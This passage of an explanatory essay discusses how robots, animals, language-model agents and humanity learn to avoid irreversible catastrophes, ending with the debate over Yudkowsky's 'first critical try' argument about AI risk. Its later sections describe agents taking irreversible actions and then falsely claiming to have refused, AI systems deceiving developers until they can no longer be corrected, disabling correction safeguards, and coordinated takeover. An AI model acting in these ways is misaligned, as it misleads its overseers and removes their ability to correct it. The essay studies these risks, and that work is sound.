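The full new method averaged 66.8%, against 45.4% for the published planner. The new method without its third component came second, at 60.0%. That component lets a plan depend on what the robot will see on the way, which helps when a switch shows which door is locked, but not when ice gives way without warning.

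The method did worse than simpler ones on the last three tasks, which involve handling objects. Even with the danger switched off, a planner that predicts a single future did poorly on these tasks and never delivered the cube. The arm fills most of the image, so moving the cube barely changes the world model's representation of the image. The planner therefore drops the cube and moves the arm to match its position in the goal image.

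The recorded runs included many disasters. For the arm with the wider patch, more than 3,000 of the 15,000 episodes (about 22%) ended with a broken arm. A company would not deliberately break that many real arms to collect data, although a large fleet might build up a smaller set of breakages by accident. If no falls had been recorded, the sampled futures would not include any, and the robot would probably cross the ice.

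Irreversibility can also be inferred from recordings. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict which of two events in a run came first. A vase is always whole before it is broken, so the order is easy to predict and the change is probably irreversible. If a door opens as often as it closes, the network can do no better than chance, and the change is probably reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a reversibility classifier to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

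The order of events is an imperfect guide to reversibility, since a robot that does its chores in a fixed sequence will make reversible steps look final. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing events only within a fixed window of time, which can miss long routes back to an earlier state, and for applying one threshold to every kind of action. It proposes estimating reversibility directly from experience and adding a rollback that undoes bad steps, though rollback cannot help a robot that has already fallen off a cliff.

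### Records of safe behaviour only

Now suppose the robot's only data come from a guide who never went within two metres of the edge. The data would be the same whether those two metres were safe or deadly. A safety critic trained on these data will still score a step near the edge, but the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The same gap can appear even when the data include failures. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They had recordings of spills and a world model in which the arm could practise. The usual method uses the world model to train a cautious safety policy, along with a critic that evaluates its actions. The cautious policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic learns little about grasping. In use, the critic has to evaluate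 a different policy that tries to pick up the bag, so it is least reliable on the actions it most needs to check.

They solved this by taking half of the critic's practice runs from a policy that tries to do the task. In a test where the arm followed a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a critic without this mixture allowed erratic movements and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. They also smoothed the signal that marks a failure, because with a plain label of "spilled" or "not spilled", nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment. The smoother signal shows which actions bring a spill closer.

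With both changes, the arm picked up the bag safely in 80% of 60 trials and stalled in the rest. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 38% and spilled in the other 62%. A simpler filter, which handed control to the cautious policy whenever danger was near, also prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm often stopped before lifting the bag.

A learner with no examples of failure needs an assumption about the actions that nobody demonstrated. If it has a mentor, it can ask about them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead treats unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe. Its simulated robot received 40 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, all free of safety violations. The robot could see its task reward but not the penalty for a violation.

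Their method uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The penalty for an unfamiliar state is the logarithm of that probability, which is −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The method also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above a comparable demonstrated one, so that a high reward is less likely to lead it into unfamiliar states. The table compares this learner with a standard one that pursued only the reward. The human demonstrators' cost was always zero.

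| Task | Cost, standard learner | Cost, with demonstrations | Reward, standard learner | Reward, with demonstrations | Reward, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Drive to the right button | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push a box with a car | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

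The demonstrations cut the cost by between 30% and 92%, but never to zero, which the humans achieved. In the last two tasks, the learner's reward was negative and it still committed many violations. The method also needs practice in the environment, where the learner commits violations without being told that it has done so. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a violation only adds to a score, but a robot that learned this way near a real cliff might be destroyed during training.

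### Inherited and copied fear

Evolution can make a population wary of a fatal danger even though no animal learns from its own death. Suppose a population of monkeys starts with equal numbers of a wary type and a bold type, and offspring inherit their parents' type. In each generation, snakes kill 1% of the wary monkeys and 5% of the bold ones before they can breed. The ratio of wary to bold monkeys then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95 per generation, reaching about 62 to 1 after 100 generations.

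The arithmetic is the same as for AIXI, the theoretical agent that becomes more confident that its environment is safe the longer it survives. But selection acts on different ways of behaving in the same world, so survival favours cautious monkeys, whereas AIXI compares beliefs about which world it is in, so its survival favours the belief that its world is safe. Many monkeys die in the process of selection, which works only for dangers that recur over many generations.

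Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that mammals have evolved a specialised fear system that responds most readily to ancient threats, works automatically and is hard to overrule by reasoning. Yet monkeys do not seem to inherit a full fear of snakes. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarises a 1980 experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price in which ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys had to reach past a snake to get food. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear, even of toy snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys barely reacted.

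Laboratory monkeys could learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment in which six monkeys without this fear watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six readily learned to fear and avoid snakes, even in new settings. Mineka and Cook later found that a single session was enough. Observers that could not see the snake were distressed at first by the other monkey's fear but stopped reacting in later sessions. Those that could see it stayed afraid, which suggests they had learned to fear the snake itself.

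Monkeys do not learn to fear every object equally well by watching others. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, observers had learned to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit. Evolution seems to have given monkeys a strong prior about what might be dangerous, which they combine with evidence from other monkeys' reactions. The prior speeds up learning about threats their ancestors faced, but it would hinder learning about a new threat that resembled something harmless.

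The videotapes also show how copied fear can mislead. The toy crocodile had never hurt anyone, and the observers had no way to know that the experimenters had edited the film. Observers can also copy calm. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that monkeys that had first watched a calm companion with a snake later learned little or no fear from a frightened one. Their lack of fear is reasonable if the calm companion knew the snake was harmless, but it puts them in danger if that companion was merely lucky.

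### What language-model agents know from text

A large language model learns from text, which includes many accounts of wiped disks and emails sent to the wrong person. A model that works as an agent, with access to someone's files or bank account, can therefore learn that a deletion is permanent without deleting anything. Text also describes how losses affected people, which a recording of safe behaviour cannot show. It is a worse guide to how often things go wrong, because people are more likely to write about losing a database than about a day when nothing went wrong.

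Such knowledge prevents harm only if the agent uses it before acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents with access to software tools recognise when they should not act. One failure it identifies is "post-hoc abstention", in which an agent carries out an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. The agent can evidently describe the problem, but does so only after acting.

An agent can try to avoid fatal outcomes by predicting the consequences of each action before taking it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, agents that receive them as optional advice, and agents whose actions the predictions can restrict. The predictions did not always make the agents safer.

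Other experiments suggest possible reasons. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that imagine the results of their actions in a simulated household. Much of the benefit came from restating, at the moment of choice, what the agent already knew. Notes that recalled earlier events took less computation and could provide part of the same benefit. Such a reminder might well stop an agent from deleting a file it knows is the only copy, but an agent that has never checked for other copies can't learn from the reminder that there are none.

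*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models misjudge the effects of actions nobody has taken. This is a serious weakness when everyone has avoided an action for good reason. In the board game Diplomacy, where several players move at once, a model predicted the result of each candidate move and the agent chose the one with the best predicted result. When the model did not know the other players' moves, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the real one.

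An agent that picks the best of several uncertain predictions tends to overestimate the plan it chooses. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated of 10 candidates will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the highest-rated of 100 about 2.5 points better. If some of the errors are overlooked dangers, considering more plans makes the agent more likely to choose one whose danger the model has missed.

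An agent can also check the real situation instead of imagining it, but checking is not always harmless. In the tasks of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), reading information can change what the agent can do afterwards, much as opening a single-use link uses it up. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark was known to have this feature.

Agents can also stop when a task looks risky. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents became safer when they could selectively quit. The test used ToolEmu, a framework in which another language model simulates the responses of tools such as an email account or a bank. The agent's actions have no real consequences, so it can make the same fatal mistake repeatedly. But the simulated bank can fail only in ways that the language model can generate, and that model learned about such failures largely from the same kind of text as the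 agent.

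## Catastrophes that would leave nobody to learn from them

Language models know about wiped disks because people who lost their files survived to write about it, but nobody has written about human extinction from experience. If humanity as a whole is the learner, most substitutes for direct experience disappear. Humanity has no mentor who has already faced the danger, no second population whose losses it can count, and no owner who would discover the damage afterwards. Its long survival puts an upper bound on the natural extinction rate, but is no evidence about newly invented dangers. People therefore have to rely mostly on arguments, which can be wrong.

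### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Safety reports sometimes give a catastrophe an extremely low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

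Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A much lower calculated probability would hardly change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator. If 10^−40 replaces one in a billion in the example, the total is still one in a million.

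A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. Flaws can enter at three levels:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
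- **Model.** The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so that chance is roughly the probability someone would assign to the catastrophe without the argument.

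Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid every action, even though nobody can ever rule out a hidden flaw. They say that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil, for example, could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million.

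### Cosmic rays and surviving stars

Critics of particle colliders feared three disasters: vacuum decay, microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, and *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The main evidence against all three is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the LHC Safety Assessment Group noted that some of these collisions have more energy than the LHC's, and that the Earth, the Sun and denser stars have survived them.

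*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates the numbers of collisions. The last column below applies the rule of three to these estimates, treating ten years of LHC collisions as one trial.

| | High-energy collisions | Equivalent ten-year LHC runs | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC in ten years | 10^17 | 1 | – |
| Earth in 4 billion years | 6 × 10^22 | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
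| Sun in 4 billion years | 7 × 10^26 | 7 billion | 1 in 2.4 billion |

The Earth's record alone is less reassuring than it seems. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 1 in 200,000 amounts to 32,500 expected deaths. Researchers also dispute whether survivors can take their own planet's survival at face value as evidence of safety. Distant stars avoid that problem, except in the case of vacuum decay, and give humanity something like the second population it otherwise lacks.

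The bounds assume that cosmic-ray and collider collisions are equally dangerous, which may be false. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products move fast and may pass straight through a planet. When two beams collide head-on, they can leave slow products, which might stay. Ord and colleagues praise a study by Giddings and Mangano that addresses this problem for black holes by combining three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

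If each of the three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion cases. But suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a misunderstanding about gravity that undermines all of them. A joint failure is then about 10,000 times as likely. A fourth argument would help only if it did not share that weakness.

Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A 1999 analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet at RHIC, an American collider, below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

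Ord and colleagues add that RHIC ran for five years on a safety case that was flawed because it ignored observer selection, until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the original reasoning was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken.

For the LHC, they imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, staying within that limit requires the chance of disaster to be below 0.15% if it is flawed. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. This seems somewhat harsh, since an error in one step would leave much of the other evidence standing, including the evidence from stars. The collider's own record has added little to that evidence, because more than ten years of operation without a disaster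 would, by itself, rule out only an annual risk above about 25%.

### The first critical try

No natural process has tested advanced artificial intelligence billions of times. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have to make it safe on the "first critical try". The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, hosts on its website. The argument concerns *alignment*, which here means getting an AI system not to turn against people. Its premises are roughly these:

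1. At some point, an AI system will be able to kill everyone if it tries.
2. If it does, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods only on systems, or in situations, that could not lead to that outcome.
4. Methods that pass those tests may fail later, because greater ability brings new options and new problems.
5. Nobody understands these systems well enough to make up for the missing tests with theory.
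6. Stopping at weak systems is no solution, because someone else will build a stronger one.

Yudkowsky concludes that, with current methods, the critical try will almost certainly fail. A critical try is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water might be poisoned. People drink it anyway because they have good reason to think it isn't. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to show that AI developers have no comparable reason.

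Premise 4 rests partly on the possibility that an AI will deceive its developers. An AI with goals its developers would not allow has a reason to behave well while they can still change it. Yudkowsky guesses that if deliberate deception first appears at a typical point among the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), about half of those problems will appear only after it. Researchers could provoke some of these problems early in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form and find a remedy that still works in a stronger system.

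Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides time into "Before", when no AI could kill everyone, and "After", when one or more could. Developers have to do work Before that will hold up After.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One of the essay's examples is the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost in the 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked and built up during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in zero gravity.

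An error can also destroy the means of repairing it. Engineers could update the Viking 1 lander's software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive updates.

These cases show that careful people can fail at something new, but not how often they do. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of people getting something complex right the first time, after practising in similar situations with lower stakes. Examples of success and failure are both easy to find, but neither set is a random sample of difficult projects.

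### What weak systems can reveal about strong ones

Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI with lending someone $10 to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. How much the lender learns depends on the kind of thief they fear. Suppose an honest borrower always returns the $10, a careless thief keeps it one time in five, and a patient thief keeps it one time in a hundred and otherwise waits for the billion.

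| After 100 loans, all repaid | Shift in the odds towards honesty |
|---|---|
| Compared with a careless thief | About 5 billion to 1 |
| Compared with a patient thief | 2.7 to 1 |
| Compared with a thief who never keeps $10 | None |

In the last row, more loans would not help, just as a million steps on a safe path taught AIXI nothing about the cliff.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will make clumsy attempts at deception before skilled ones. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, a reader collected earlier replies to the argument. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected people to learn a great deal from "experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another researcher, thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it. Developers would then catch these attempts and could work on the cause before any system learned to wait until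 it could succeed.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had denied only that people would learn enough from weaker systems, not that they could learn from them at all. Another commenter objected that "enough" is a question of quantity, and that the essay's analogies do not show how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. That objection seems right, and it also applies to the optimists, because catching one clumsy deception doesn't show what share of the dangerous ones will be clumsy.

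Developers may also be able to correct mistakes that they fail to prevent. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let a developer detect a misaligned early system and change course. Any such plan can fail as Viking 1 did, when a fault disables the means of correction, and an AI could disable them on purpose. The plan is stronger if several safeguards work in different ways, for the same reason that independent arguments help in the collider case.

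Current language models offer only limited reassurance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writes that most of them are "pretty well aligned" but that the general problem remains open.

Carlsmith also questions whether any single AI needs to reach the position described in premise 1. People could try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system, but they might need other AI systems to do so, and those might together be able to take over. Coordination would make a takeover easier but might not be necessary. People might be unable to respond if many systems seized power separately within a short time, perhaps during a war, but would have more time to correct each failure if the same failures were spread over years.

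### Can anyone put a number on it?

Some researchers reject estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI before considering the premises behind them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

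*Induction* estimates the probability of an event from how often similar events have happened, as when an insurer uses records of past car accidents. No past events are similar to human extinction by AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

*Deduction* starts from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has an equally reliable model of technical progress and government.

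That leaves *subjective judgement*. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasting specialists, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

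One expert's estimates can also differ. *The Problem*, another MIRI document, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the "existential threat" at more than 50%. The two estimates may not be for the same event or period.

Narayanan and Kapoor think track records could not show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better under a standard scoring rule.

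The calculation overstates the difficulty because it gives the two forecasters different questions. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. By the rule of three, a forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events already looks too pessimistic if none of them happens. The stronger objection is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, which is much like the transfer problem in premise 4.

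Their criticism also applies to the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend. No model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess. In the collider case, the guess is still useful, because almost any plausible value shows that 10^−40 is not the real risk. For AI, the guess largely determines the answer. Suppose one argument puts the chance of doom at 99% and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If we guess that each argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is, the estimates become 72% and 3%. The 3% comes almost entirely from the two guessed numbers.

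### Why people use the estimates anyway

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted with the reply, one benefit is accountability, because others can use the numbers to check who has been right about AI progress. Such checks are possible for milestones along the way, which Narayanan and Kapoor are also willing to forecast, but not for extinction itself. The podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, but they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only to basing policy on these particular estimates.

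A better reply is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before its fatal launch in 1986, also without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough probabilities based on expert judgement. It adds that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny, so acting on them does not mean letting a minuscule probability of a huge loss decide everything.

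Rough numbers can be good enough for some decisions. Both medians from the tournament justify a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. If a precaution is worth taking only above 1%, the AI experts' median justifies it but the forecasters' does not. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both medians may be far too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof.

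The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejects restrictions on AI development on the grounds that they are likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how the authors could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also work if the risk is high. The essay's argument about unreliable forecasts does not answer these questions, because refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make either policy safe.

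In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and in work published in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would let people learn from smaller failures and build up resilience. If a fault causes 100 minor incidents for every catastrophe, in random order, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 1%. If people act only after the tenth incident, the chance of a catastrophe before they act is 9.5%. Serious but survivable incidents do happen, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But if the fault appears only in systems able to defeat all resistance, as Yudkowsky expects of the worst faults, there may be no minor incidents to learn from.

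### Evidence that could change minds

Each side's evidence bears on different parts of the argument. The last column lists observations that could shift opinion before any catastrophe.

| Disputed claim | Main support | Main objection | What could shift opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI will be able to defeat all resistance | AI has no known ceiling at human ability | Defences can improve too, and power can stay spread out | Realistic trials of the strongest agents against defenders with similar AI |
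| Lessons from weak systems will not carry over | A capable deceiver would hide, and Mars Observer passed its tests | Clumsy deception may come first, and the Moon landing worked | How often tests on one generation of models predict the failures of the next |
| Nobody could correct a serious failure in time | Viking 1 lost its means of repair | Gradual deployment gives warnings | How long people take to find and repair a fault, compared with how long the system needs to do lasting harm |
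| The risk is high enough to justify restrictions | Many experts give several per cent or more | Estimates differ by a factor of 100 and have no tested basis | A model of AI accidents that correctly predicts many smaller ones |

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on AI and whose critics accuse them of endangering the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains too little evidence of this kind. It is fair to ask for more, but the absence of decisive evidence neither refutes nor confirms an argument that such evidence will come too late.

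Comparing successive generations of models is probably the most useful test, because researchers can repeat it. Before each new model, developers could list the failures they expect, then check how often they were right. A long run of surprises would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while a long run of correct forecasts would be weaker evidence for the optimists' view, because none of those forecasts would have been about a system that could actually win. Forecasts of rare failures in language models have a similar limit.

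Looking inside the system could reduce that dependence on behaviour. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter placed much of their remaining hope in *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, because it might reveal a critical failure while people could still stop it. Researchers could test such methods by training models with hidden aims and having a separate team try to find those aims without being told what they are. If the team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, a model that hid its aims and waited to act on them would be less of a worry, although the test would cover only aims that somebody had thought to plant.
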